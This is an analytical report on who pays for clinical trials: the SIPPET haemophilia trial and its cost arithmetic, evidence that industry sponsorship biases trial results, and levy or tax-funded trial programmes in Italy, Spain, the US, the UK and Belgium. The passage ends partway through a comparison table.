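Many doctors changed their practice despite the EMA's advice. In a survey of American haemophilia specialists, 60% had reservations about SIPPET's design, yet the use of recombinant products for previously untreated children fell from 70% to 28%. Italian centres also began using plasma products more often for these children. The World Federation of Hemophilia advised doctors in its 2020 guidelines not to treat the two classes as equivalent and to discuss both with families. In a 2024 guideline, the International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis conditionally recommended plasma products over standard recombinant ones for children starting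 preventive treatment. The recommendation covered only the plasma products that SIPPET had tested.

By then the question was already becoming less important. Emicizumab, an antibody that replaces part of factor VIII's function, prevents bleeding without exposing the child to factor VIII. In a European registry, 44% of previously untreated children with severe disease were receiving it by 2022. The incidence of inhibitors fell from 24% in 2016 to 6% in 2022. Peyvandi and colleagues warn that some inhibitors may only be delayed, because the children will still need factor VIII for surgery or a serious injury.

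SIPPET's investigators recruited their first patients in 2010, at least three years after the calls that funded them, and published in 2016. For perhaps six years after that, nearly every family still faced the choice between the two classes. The result would have been more valuable if a faster programme had produced it sooner.

### Could one trial have repaid the rare-disease calls?

Traversa and colleagues argued that SIPPET could save the health service more in a single year than AIFA had allocated to all 62 rare-disease studies. They started from Italian spending on factor VIII, about €200 million in 2015. Recombinant products accounted for 80% of use, and plasma products cost at least 30% less. Multiplying these figures gives

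$$€200 \text{ million} \times 0.80 \times 0.30 = €48 \text{ million},$$

three and a half times the €13.7 million that AIFA approved for the calls.

The multiplication treats the 80% as a share of spending, whereas it is a share of the quantity used. Since recombinant products cost more, their share of spending was higher. If a plasma product costs 70% as much per unit, the saving from replacing every recombinant dose is

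$$€200 \text{ million} \times \frac{0.80 \times 0.30}{0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.70} \approx €51 \text{ million}.$$

This correction slightly helps the argument, but the assumption that every patient would switch remains a problem. Recovering €13.7 million in a year would require moving about 27% of recombinant use to plasma products, and SIPPET's findings don't support a change on that scale because the trial tested small boys at the start of treatment. Adults who have taken recombinant factor VIII for years without developing an inhibitor are unlikely to develop one later, and a health service that wanted to move them to a cheaper product could have done so without the trial.

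New patients use very little of the total. Arcieri, Calizzani and colleagues (2017) agree that previously untreated patients are unlikely to have contributed to Italy's rising demand for plasma products, partly because there are so few of them. Mannucci, one of SIPPET's two leaders, also signed their letter, *Recommendations for factor VIII product source to treat patients with haemophilia A*. *The increased demand for plasma-derived factor VIII in Italy* (Coppola, Santagostino and colleagues, 2017) attributes the growth to adults. The growth also took place between 2011 and 2014, before SIPPET had reported any results. According to the *Italian Registry of Congenital Bleeding Disorders*, almost all patients under ten who needed factor VIII were still using recombinant products.

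If newly treated children used 1% of Italy's recombinant factor VIII, an illustrative figure, moving all of them to plasma products would save about €500,000 a year. At that rate, it would take 27 years to cover the cost of the funding calls. The savings may be even smaller, because children need the plasma product mainly for their first 50 treatment days, which take about six months at two doses a week. In a later study of 87 children who then switched to recombinant products, only one developed a new inhibitor. If families followed this course, the health service would save almost nothing on the price of the drug.

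The calculation also assumes that prices would not change. Makers of recombinant products would probably have cut theirs to avoid losing most of the market, which would also have saved money. But plasma companies would have had to find enough donated plasma to meet a fivefold increase in demand.

Avoided inhibitors are a better argument for the trial. If 30 newly diagnosed boys a year started on plasma products instead of recombinant ones, SIPPET's rates imply about three fewer high-titre inhibitors a year, or 29 over ten years. The rare-disease calls would then pay for themselves if each avoided inhibitor saved about €470,000 over a patient's life. That is plausible, because inhibitors make every bleed harder to treat. LFB describes the lifetime cost as potentially extremely high, but it sells plasma products and gives no figure. The figure of 30 boys is invented, however, and the difference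 in high-titre inhibitors could be due to chance. Emicizumab has also since reduced the number of children who face the choice.

### How much six successes can prove

Italian researchers randomised 365 people with a rare blood disease and settled how doctors should treat them. That one trial is enough to refute critics who doubt that hospitals and universities can organise demanding trials without a company in charge. The rituximab decision shows that an agency can turn a study it paid for into a benefit for patients.

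The examples are much weaker evidence about what the next €10 million would buy. Traversa and colleagues chose the four breakthroughs from 62 projects after the results were known, and the best results in any large group are partly luck. By 2015, researchers had published 21 of the programme's randomised trials. Even if none of the treatments in those trials really differed, we would expect about one trial to show a significant difference at the usual 5% threshold. This is only a small concern for the haematocrit trial and SIPPET, because chance alone would produce differences as large as theirs less than 1% of the time. The figure for the transplant trial is 2.6%, so its result most needs repeating.

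All six studies also come from the rare-disease calls, which received only a small part of the programme's early money. A trial in a common disease that showed a shorter or cheaper treatment was good enough could save far more than any of these, though the trial would also cost more.

It is also unclear how much credit the levy deserves. Telethon was supporting the gene therapy before AIFA joined, and a foundation and three manufacturers also supported SIPPET, so two of the four breakthroughs might have happened without the levy, perhaps later or with fewer patients. The levy's contribution is easiest to defend for trials whose results could not have increased any company's sales, such as the trial of haematocrit targets.

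## Whether trials differ by who sponsors them

A single trial can't show whether its funders influenced the result. Three makers of plasma products helped pay for SIPPET, which favoured plasma products, but the result might have been the same without their money. Researchers have therefore compared large numbers of trials by who paid for them. They usually count a trial as industry-sponsored if a company ran it or paid for any part of it, which is a broader definition than being legally responsible for the trial, so their comparisons don't separate the effect of a company's money from the effect of its control.

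### Seventy-five comparisons

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues wrote the standard reference, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They found 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

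| Measure | Industry-sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

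A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 independent studies favour a drug, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones do. The reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They could say almost nothing about harms. The link between sponsorship and conclusions looked the same for drugs and devices, so including devices probably doesn't distort the figures much.

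*Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, a 2003 review, reported an odds ratio of 4.05 for outcomes that favoured the sponsor. Odds ratios make differences between common events look large, so this result is closer to Cochrane's than it appears. From a starting rate of 60 in 100, an odds ratio of 4.05 gives about 86 in 100, compared with 76 under Cochrane's ratio. Cochrane's estimate has hardly changed since its previous edition, which put the efficacy ratio at 1.24, according to AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary for American family doctors. No edition later than 2017 seems to exist, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, still uses the 2017 figures.

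Reviewers usually assess a trial's risk of bias with a checklist. They check whether the assignment of patients to treatments was truly random, whether doctors could foresee it, how many patients dropped out and whether the researchers reported every outcome they had promised. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on any of these points, and the sponsored ones did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The checklists therefore don't detect whatever makes the results of sponsored trials more favourable. Lisa Bero, one of Lundh's co-authors, complained in Medical Xpress (2017) that no standard tool counts industry sponsorship itself as a risk of bias.

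A checklist of this kind would pick up SIPPET's predictable blocks of two, but a well-run trial against too weak a dose of the older drug could get full marks. It would also miss trials that never reached a journal. In the earlier invented example, 30% of new drugs are better than the old treatment, and a positive result from a fair trial makes a doctor 87% confident. Suppose that each company instead runs four fair trials of its drug and publishes only a positive one. The doctor's confidence should then be

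$$\frac{0.3\,(1-0.2^4)}{0.3\,(1-0.2^4) + 0.7\,(1-0.95^4)} \approx 0.70,$$

even though every one of the trials was flawless.

The gap could also arise without bias, because companies drop weak drugs early and the drugs they take into large trials may be better than those that universities test. This is hard to rule out because most of Cochrane's papers compare trials of different drugs. Some narrower comparisons find a smaller gap. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85% of industry-funded trials had a positive main result, compared with 67% of the others. The figures were 85% and 71% among trials that tested against an active drug, and 89% and 80% among those that tested against placebo or nothing. Neither subgroup difference was statistically significant, but only 37 trials in the study lacked industry funding. *Inadequate Reporting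 of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports no link between funding and effect size in cardiovascular trials, though it too had few independent trials to compare.

### The same two drugs under different sponsors

The economist Tamar Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders. Wyeth launched the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and funded 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor was more effective in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three that other funders paid for. Effexor's quality can't explain the difference, because all 17 trials compared the same two drugs.

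Oostrom took her trials from two large reviews of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Her main analysis covers 509 published, randomised, double-blind trials. She counts a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer funded the trial, employed an author or was listed in the authors' declared interests.

The antidepressant paroxetine shows how the calculation works. In trials its maker sponsored, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded and 31% on placebo did. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%. The effect of sponsorship is the difference between the two advantages:

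$$(47 - 31) - (25 - 23) = 14 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Subtracting the placebo group's results matters because patients on placebo also did better in the sponsored trials. Those trials may have recruited people who were more likely to recover anyway. Oostrom could make this comparison for 42 combinations of drugs, and in 31 of them the drug did better when sponsored.

To combine all the pairs, she estimated

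$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Sponsor}_{ij} + G_{d(i),\,p(j)} + X_{ij}\gamma + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is how well the drug in group $i$ of trial $j$ did compared with placebo, or with the least effective drug if the trial had no placebo. $\text{Sponsor}_{ij}$ is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 otherwise. The term $G$ gives each drug its own baseline against each rival, so $\beta$ depends only on differences between trials of the same pair of drugs. $X$ adjusts for the rating scale and the period of publication.

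The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.17 standard deviations. The average advantage of a drug in these trials was 0.35, so sponsorship made a drug look 49% more effective. It also raised the chance of a statistically significant advantage by 10 percentage points, from a base of 24%.

Trials of the same pair can still differ in other ways. Sponsored trials took place about four years earlier on average, when a new drug's results may have been good by chance. Adjusting for the time since approval lowers the effect to 0.14, and giving more weight to larger trials lowers it to 0.10, about a third of the average advantage. Both estimates remain statistically significant. For antipsychotics alone, the effect is smaller and could be due to chance. The results may not apply to drugs whose benefit shows up in a blood test, because psychiatrists measure depression by rating patients' behaviour, which leaves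 more room for judgement. The method also cannot estimate the effect for the newest drugs in the sample, those without generic competitors, because no pair of them had trials under different sponsors.

### How much is due to unpublished trials

Oostrom also had data on 77 trials that never appeared in a journal. A result one standard deviation better made publication about 15 percentage points more likely for sponsored drugs but only 3 points more likely for unsponsored ones, and the 3-point increase could be due to chance.

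She then estimated how far the 0.17 would fall if every trial were public. Adding each of the 77 once reduces it by 20%. But many more trials are probably missing, since she found results for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If each unpublished trial she knew of stands for four, the effect falls by about half. If every trial in her sample, published or not, stands for four, it falls by about 90%.

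Oostrom reaches the 90% figure by counting each known unpublished trial 19 times and assuming that the missing trials resemble it. Some of the missing trials probably have no result to hide, because an antidepressant trial can run out of patients, as some of AIFA's early projects did. She calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and concludes that non-publication explains most of the effect. That is plausible, but the range from 20% to 90% is a fairer summary of what she knows.

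The trial features she could observe, such as dose, length and the patients' age and severity of illness, explain only 4% of the effect, though this estimate is imprecise (confidence interval −38% to 45%). She could not observe how closely doctors monitored patients or how willing patients were to keep taking the drug.

Her method leaves out the effect of two decisions that sponsors make. It compares trials of the same pair of drugs, so it doesn't capture the choice of comparator, and she reports separately that companies do pick weaker drugs to test theirs against. It also uses one standard outcome per drug class, so it doesn't capture the choice of which result to emphasise. The full advantage of being the sponsor could therefore be larger than 49%.

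Non-publication also misleads doctors more than the FDA, because doctors mostly depend on journals, while companies send the agency their trial reports. Oostrom calculates that without the sponsorship effect, the share of drugs in her sample with FDA approval would drop from 77% to 70%. That is doubtful if missing papers are the main cause of the effect, because the FDA would still receive the unpublished results.

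### When researchers had to name their outcome in advance

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs or supplements for heart and circulatory disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a public funder within the NIH, supported all of them. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

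All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their planned outcomes publicly on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, they could have claimed success in almost half of the later trials, not far below the earlier rate.

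Other things changed around 2000 too. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which makes it harder for an extra drug to show a benefit. The NHLBI became directly involved in nearly 80% of its trials, having previously left most of them to outside researchers. The later trials also tended to measure more serious outcomes. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, against 4 of the 25 later ones. But the change in outcomes can't explain most of the fall, because among the trials that counted events such as deaths, strokes and heart attacks, successes still dropped from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

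Every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed. Kaplan and Irvin accept this and don't claim that registration caused the fall. But Oostrom's data fit that explanation. Her sponsorship effect was 0.22 before 2005, when leading journals began to insist on registration, and about 0.07 afterwards. The two studies probably reflect different practices. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers nearly always publish those, so selective choice of outcomes is the likelier explanation in their sample. Oostrom held the outcome fixed, which leaves unpublished trials as the explanation in hers.

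The heart trials somewhat weaken the case against companies. If NIH-funded researchers also reported flattering results when nobody held them to a plan, trials can mislead even when the sponsor has no product to sell. And if public funders adopted registration earlier than companies did, part of the gap between their trials in Cochrane's older papers may reflect stricter reporting rather than the sponsor's interests.

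### Company money without company control

Companies contributed money or medicines to at least 23 of the 25 later heart trials. A public institute had approved the funding and usually helped run the trial. Because 23 of the 25 found no benefit, company support evidently didn't guarantee a good result for the drug. Kaplan and Irvin suggest, as a reason for caution, that companies may design trials to show that a drug works, while the NHLBI funds trials of questions that are really open. Trials of open questions would produce fewer successes whoever controlled them.

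*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives a more direct comparison, because all 409 trials in the relevant analysis had some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded entirely by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The figures were 91% for trials with a company employee among the authors and 79% for those without. Results were also favourable more often when only company staff had analysed the trial (93% against 87%), though that difference could be due to chance. This pattern is what one would expect if company control over a trial influences its results in addition to company funding. But it could also arise if companies share the cost and authorship of the trials they are least sure will favour them.

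When Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials, in which the sponsor of one trial might be the rival of another, the effect was 0.25. When she compared industry-funded trials with trials that had no interested sponsor, it was 0.16. The difference between these estimates may be chance, but the first shows that results depend on which drug the sponsor makes, even when industry funds every trial. A pooled fund also holds industry's money, but it doesn't tie a trial's funding to the company whose drug is being tested.

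There is little evidence on trials without any company involved. Only 54 of Oostrom's 509 published trials had no sponsored drug. Government agencies funded 20 of these, and another 32 declared no government or industry funding and had a first author at a university or hospital. Better evidence may come if authors follow *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials that asks them to describe the source of funding and the funder's exact role in design, conduct and analysis. Reviewers could then compare company-funded trials that the company controlled with those it didn't. One of the guide's model statements is for a Merck trial in which the company took part in everything from the design to the writing. Another is for a trial funded by charities and a UN programme, which had no other role.

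### Funding also changes what doctors believe

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) showed 269 internists abstracts of invented trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was, through features such as blinding, sample size and the number of dropouts. They also varied the funding disclosure, with some abstracts naming a drug company and others the NIH.

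Doctors trusted the more rigorous trials more. But whatever a trial's quality, they were less willing to believe it or prescribe the drug it tested if a company had funded the trial. According to NEJM Clinician, they trusted NIH-funded trials most.

NEJM's blog post *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) explains that the doctors knew the trials were not real and that the experiment was about funding. That may have made them more suspicious than they would be at work. Two later experiments found less effect from disclosing funding. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists gave an abstract almost the same credibility score with an industry disclosure (4.64) as without one (4.76). They gave positive results a lower score (4.29) than negative ones (5.10). *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial among general practitioners,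 also found no evidence of a large effect on confidence.

Kesselheim and colleagues worried that doctors would ignore good research, and argued that a trial's rigour should determine its credibility (Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). But Cochrane's reviewers found that sponsored trials appear as rigorous as others and still report more favourable results. A doctor who sees two equally rigorous abstracts therefore has some reason to trust the company's less. Doctors can only guess how much less to trust it, so they will believe some bad trials and ignore some good ones. An independent trial that confirms a company's finding could be useful for this reason alone, although the Dutch result suggests that many doctors wouldn't notice who had funded it.

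### What a fund has to control

The evidence that sponsors influence trials is strongest for the publication step. A fund can do little about publication of companies' own trials, and Oostrom's results strengthen the case for the cheaper remedy there, compulsory registration and disclosure. For the trials it pays for, a fund can make publication a condition of the grant, as AIFA now does.

Control of the analysis matters for independent researchers too, if Kaplan and Irvin are right. A fund needs researchers to enter the main outcome in a public register before the first patient joins, and someone has to check the final paper against that entry. Most of AIFA's early projects were missing from public registers, so readers had no registered outcome to check the results against, as with American heart trials from the 1980s.

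The effect of the choice of question and comparator is harder to measure, and no study of comparable quality has estimated its size. But reporting rules can't make up for trials that nobody ran, so a fund with a few million euros a year should pay for comparisons missing from the journals before repeating published ones. It also has to prevent applicants from choosing a weak comparator or a poor dose. AIFA leaves the design to applicants, but a stricter fund could specify the comparator and its dose in the call for proposals.

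Independent trials often still need support from a manufacturer. *SPIRIT 2025* counts free drugs, equipment, statistical analysis and medical writers as financial support. Free drugs are the easiest to accept safely, if the supply contract gives the manufacturer no say over the protocol, the data or the date of publication. A fund gives up much of its control over a trial if it lets the manufacturer's statisticians analyse the results or the manufacturer's writers draft the paper.

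## Industry-financed and tax-financed trial programmes in other countries

Spain charges drug companies according to their sales instead of their spending on promotion. The United States charges health insurers, and in Britain drug companies pay into a fund that mostly helps to run company trials. Britain and Belgium also pay for independent trials from ordinary taxes, which raises the question of whether a levy achieves anything that taxes do not.

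### Spain: a levy on sales

Companies whose products Spanish pharmacies dispense at the health service's expense must pay the state a share of those sales every four months. The medicines law, which the official gazette publishes in its current form (in Boletín Oficial del Estado (2015)), sets the rate at 1.5% on the first €3 million of sales in each period and 2% on the rest. A company with sales of $S$ million euros, where $S$ is above 3, therefore owes, in millions,

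$$(1-r)\,(0.02\,S - 0.015).$$

Here $r$ is a discount that depends on how the industry ministry rates the company. An "acceptable" company gets 5% off and an "excellent" one 25%. Companies with either of the top two ratings can get another 10% off for joining certain research consortia. A company that sells €100 million in four months owes €1.985 million with no rating, or about €1.29 million with the 25% and 10% discounts.

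The ratings come from Profarma, a scheme that promotes manufacturing, skilled jobs and exports. Profarma rated nine companies excellent in its latest round, according to Ministerio de Industria y Turismo's *Industria resuelve la convocatoria 2025 del Programa Profarma 2025/26* (2026). Spain therefore gives up part of the levy to attract investment, which may be good industrial policy but leaves less money for research.

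A levy on sales avoids one weakness of the Italian system, because a company can't reduce its bill by moving money from advertising into representatives' salaries. But the Spanish levy leaves out medicines that hospitals dispense, so a company that sells only hospital cancer drugs pays nothing. A draft law would extend the levy to hospital products, according to the trade magazine Pharmatech. The consultancy EY (2026) described the draft as still in progress in late June 2026. The industry has a strong argument against new charges, since its association Farmaindustria warns in *Medidas para acelerar la inversion biofarmaceutica en Espana* (2025) that Spain could put more than €3 billion of yearly company investment at risk if it does not become a more attractive place to invest.

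Under Spanish law, the money goes first to the Instituto de Salud Carlos III, the country's main public funder of health research, which is supposed to receive enough to meet the needs of clinical research. The rest pays for health service programmes, professional training and public education about medicines. As in Italy, the law sets no percentages, so officials decide how much is enough.

The health ministry expected to spend about €48.0 million on the non-research programmes in 2021, according to Ministerio de Sanidad's *Marco de aplicación de la disposición adicional sexta del texto refundido* (2021). These programmes included electronic prescriptions, a plan to improve the use of opioids and a campaign for bone marrow donors. The research institute's budget for the same year lists €75.0 million from "private companies" (Instituto de Salud Carlos III's *Presupuestos Generales del Estado*).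 This is probably the levy's research money, because the law sends that money to the institute, but the budget doesn't name the levy. The two sums total €123 million, about 2.6 times what Italian companies paid in 2025.

Independent trials receive a small part of this. The institute spent €14.8 million on them in 2023 and €18.8 million in 2024 (Instituto de Salud Carlos III, 2024). The 2023 figure is about a fifth of the €75.0 million that companies were due to pay the institute that year.

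Spain has at least kept its calls regular, so a researcher who misses one deadline can plan for the next. Under the rules in Instituto de Salud Carlos III's *Preguntas frecuentes AES-LEIS 2025*, anyone still leading a project from the 2022, 2023 or 2024 calls is barred from the 2025 call, and Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025) includes independent clinical research in the programme for 2026. That makes five years in a row, whereas AIFA's regular calls stopped after 2018.

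The 2025 call covers many subjects that companies neglect, such as new uses for existing drugs, antibiotic resistance, medicines for children and comparisons that matter to public health. But it excludes any active ingredient that is still under patent or data protection and has a single seller. This keeps public money from subsidising a company's own product. It also rules out the earlier example, a trial comparing six and twelve months of tablets, until the patent expires, when most of the possible saving will be gone.

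### United States: a fee on insurers

American health insurers, and employers and others who insure their own staff or members, pay a fee that helps finance the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which funds research comparing treatments, according to the IRS's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund fee (IRC 4375, 4376, and 4377)*. The fee was $3.84 per person covered for plan years ending between October 2025 and September 2026, up from $3.47 a year earlier (IRS (2025)). At that rate, it raises $384 million for every 100 million people covered.

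The yearly adjustment follows projected health spending per person, so the fund grows with the costs its research might reduce. Its income doesn't depend on how much companies advertise or how many drugs they sell.

The United States also charges insurers, which would gain from many of the missing trials, including the six-month one. Requiring every insurer to pay avoids the problem Lewis and colleagues described, in which each can wait for a competitor to fund the research.

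Insurers have their own interest in the results, because they save money whenever a cheaper treatment looks good enough. A pooled fund keeps them away from the researchers, as it would drug companies. Insurers can probably recover most of the fee through premiums, in which case insured people pay it and it works much like a small tax.

The 2010 law that created PCORI forbids it to use a threshold of dollars per quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted by the person's health, to decide which care is cost-effective or recommended. PCORI can therefore fund a trial of whether six months of treatment works as well as twelve, but it can't advise against a drug on the grounds that its benefit is too small for its price. Many of the questions it studies don't need such a threshold. One of its best-known trials, ADAPTABLE, compared two daily doses of aspirin in about 15,000 people with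 heart disease and found no clear difference in deaths, heart attacks and strokes. No company had much to gain from the answer, since aspirin has long been off patent.

The fee also applies only to plan years ending before 1 October 2029, under a ten-year extension that became law on 20 December 2019 (IRS's *10-Year extension of Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund fee*). The previous version covered plan years ending before October 2019, so the fee had already lapsed when Congress renewed it. Because the fee expires, legislators have to consider whether the programme is worth keeping, which Italian law never requires. The expiry date also makes long trials harder to plan, because a six-year trial that starts in 2026 will end after the fee expires.

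### United Kingdom: industry money for company trials

Britain's 2024 agreement on the prices of branded medicines includes a £400 million investment fund that drug companies pay for. Companies that join the agreement return part of their sales revenue to the health service, and the fund comes on top. Three-quarters of it is for clinical research, 20% for sustainable manufacturing and 5% for modernising the assessment of new treatments, according to pharmaphorum's *Details emerge of £400m investment programme tied to VPAG*. (VPAG is the agreement's abbreviation.)

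The research money totals about £300 million, and most of it helps hospitals and general practices run trials for companies. The full sum could have paid for more than 20 independent trials at €15 million each. In December 2024 the government announced £100 million for 20 regional centres (The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government to set up 20 research hubs with £100m VPAG investment* (2024)). Another £14 million went to 14 centres in general practice, according to ACCORD's *14 new centres to bring commercial research into primary care*. Both kinds of centre have "commercial research delivery" in their official names.

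The health department has also awarded £47.8 million for equipment, refurbishment and modular buildings, partly from the same fund. The money went to 51 hospital and other health service trusts and 79 primary care organisations to help them deliver "high-quality commercial research" (Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026)).

British patients may well benefit, because faster trials bring earlier access to new drugs. The centres also address the shortage of trial staff and facilities that Italian oncologists complain about. A research nurse who learns the work on a company trial can later use those skills on an independent one. But she can't work on both at once, and a centre that depends on commercial trials has a reason to put them first. In those trials, the companies still choose the question, the comparator and the outcome to measure.

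If the fund isn't delivering as planned, the companies' association can also give 12 months' notice and stop the extra payments for the last 18 months of the agreement, according to pharmaphorum's *Industry exercises option for midpoint review of VPAG Investment Fund*. The association has already asked for the review that comes before such a decision. This right is reasonable for a fund that is supposed to speed up company trials, since companies can judge whether trials have become faster. If the fund paid for independent trials, the same right would let companies withdraw after a result that hurt their sales. An independent fund needs payments that companies cannot stop, which is one advantage of a levy over a voluntary agreement.

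### Trials paid for from taxes

Britain pays for most of its independent trials separately. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which the health department finances, runs a Health Technology Assessment (HTA) programme for them. The programme commissions trials on questions that its advisers consider important to the health service, and also accepts proposals from researchers. When it commissions a trial, it can name the comparator and the main outcome before anyone applies, which removes two of the choices that let a sponsor favour its product. Researchers are expected to publish a full report in the programme's own journal, whatever they find.

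Belgium's programme is younger and smaller. The Belgian Health Care Knowledge Centre (KCE), a public research body, advised the government to spend at least €10 million to €15 million a year on publicly funded trials. One example it gave was comparing antidepressants with psychotherapy, which companies rarely do (BioVox's *Government should invest in clinical trials*). In November 2015 the health minister, Maggie De Block, told KCE to start a programme with €5 million a year for 2016 and 2017. She wanted studies that drug companies don't do, such as whether someone with high cholesterol should take a statin or change their diet and exercise more (news.belgium.be's *Les autorités fédérales investissent dans la recherche clinique* (2015)). The budget later rose to €10 million a year.

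KCE's trials must be randomised, involve several centres and have no direct commercial purpose. In its 2025 call, KCE also asked for clear value for money and a potential return on the investment, according to *KCE Trials 2025 investigator-led call*, a notice from the Brussels university ULB. The call covered drugs, devices, surgery, physiotherapy, psychotherapy and lifestyle changes.

The Italian levy is less suited to such comparisons because the law ties its research money to medicines. A trial of whether exercise works as well as a pill would have to qualify as research on medicines, and a trial comparing two operations plainly wouldn't. Legislators could give a levy a broader purpose, but drug companies could then fairly complain about paying for research on surgery.

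### Six or twelve months of trastuzumab

Trastuzumab is an antibody for breast cancers that carry large amounts of a protein called HER2. It lowers the risk that the cancer will return after surgery, but it can weaken the heart. Twelve months became the standard course because the main trials behind the drug's approval had used that length, though nobody had shown that women needed the full twelve months. The seller, like the maker of the tablets in the earlier example, had no reason to test a shorter course.

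The HTA programme paid for Persephone, a British trial that randomly assigned more than 4,000 women to six or twelve months of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab. The trial tested whether six months was "non-inferior", which meant ruling out a loss of more than 3 percentage points in the share of women who were alive and free of the disease after four years. Earl and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2019 that this share was 89.8% with twelve months and 89.4% with six.

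The hazard ratio for a relapse or death was 1.07, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.24. The upper end gives a rough idea of how bad the shorter course could be. If 89.8% of women on the long course avoid a relapse or death, and the true hazard ratio is 1.24, the share on the short course who suffer one is

$$1 - 0.898^{1.24} \approx 12.5\%,$$

compared with 10.2% on the long course. The difference of 2.3 points is inside the limit. Fewer women on the short course had to stop because of heart problems (3% against 8%).

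A company would not have run this trial, but it changed practice only modestly. A French trial of about 3,400 women found almost the same hazard ratio, but six months did not qualify as good enough under the stricter limit it had set in advance. Most guidelines still recommend twelve months, though some accept a shorter course for certain women. Some doctors and patients would reasonably reject a possible loss of 2 percentage points in exchange for less treatment and a lower risk to the heart.

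Persephone was also slow. It recruited its first patient in 2007 and published its results twelve years later, after cheaper copies of trastuzumab had reached European hospitals. The result could still spare women some treatment, but it came too late to achieve much of the potential saving. Tax funding doesn't prevent such delays, because a trial that measures relapses has to recruit thousands of patients and then wait for relapses to occur.

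Italy's levy paid for the Short-HER trial, which addressed nearly the same question. It compared nine weeks of trastuzumab with a year in about 1,250 women and could not show that nine weeks was good enough. Persephone had more than three times as many patients, which matters more for a comparison like this than the source of funding. Spain's current rules would have excluded both trials because trastuzumab was under patent and sold by only one company when they began.

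### What publicly funded trials return

In its call, KCE asks for trials that could repay their cost. The best-known evidence that trials can do this comes from a few large ones. *Publicly funded practice-oriented clinical trials* reviews the literature and concludes that public programmes could give a positive return, and it singles out one American trial as having given a substantial return.

That trial, part of the Women's Health Initiative, tested oestrogen with progestin in healthy postmenopausal women. Millions of women were taking the combination, partly because doctors hoped it would protect the heart. The trial stopped early in 2002 after women on the hormones had more breast cancers, strokes and heart disease than women on placebo, and prescriptions fell sharply.

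Roth, Etzioni and colleagues estimated the trial's return in a 2014 modelling study. They compared what happened over the next ten years with a simulation in which the trial had never taken place and women kept taking the hormones much as before. They counted the differences in cancers, heart disease, fractures and medical spending, and valued each quality-adjusted life year at $100,000. The trial had cost about $260 million, and they put its net return at $37.1 billion, or roughly $140 per dollar spent.

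Most of that figure depends on what the simulation assumes would have happened without the trial. Other studies might have turned doctors against the hormones a few years later, in which case the trial produced only the benefit from those few years. If the yearly benefit was constant and another study would have produced the same change after three years, the trial would account for three-tenths of the return, or about $11 billion. That would still be an excellent investment, so doubts about timing don't overturn the result for this trial.

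A harder problem is that economists chose this trial because it had changed practice. If a fund runs ten trials at €10 million each, and one saves €200 million while the others save nothing, the successful trial returns €20 for every euro spent, but the fund as a whole returns only €2. A country deciding whether to start a programme needs to know the fund's overall return. The claim that SIPPET could repay all of Italy's early rare-disease grants had the same problem.

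Persephone could have saved money only if doctors had shortened the course of treatment, and most did not. To estimate savings better, a fund could choose a group of trials when they start, record what the health service spends on each treatment, and measure how prescriptions change after the results. It would have to include any trials that recruited too few patients or confirmed what doctors already did.

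None of this shows whether industry or taxpayers should pay for trials. The hormone trial used public money, but it would have prevented the same number of breast cancers if drug companies had funded it through a levy and had no say in it.

### Did levy money do anything that taxes did not?

The programmes differ more in what they do with their money than in where it comes from.

| Programme | Who pays | On what base | Who sets the questions | Yearly sum | Output |
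|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: AIFA research programme | Drug companies | Promotional spending | AIFA chooses subjects, researchers propose trials | €18.6 million of new money in 2025 | 282 studies by 2018 |
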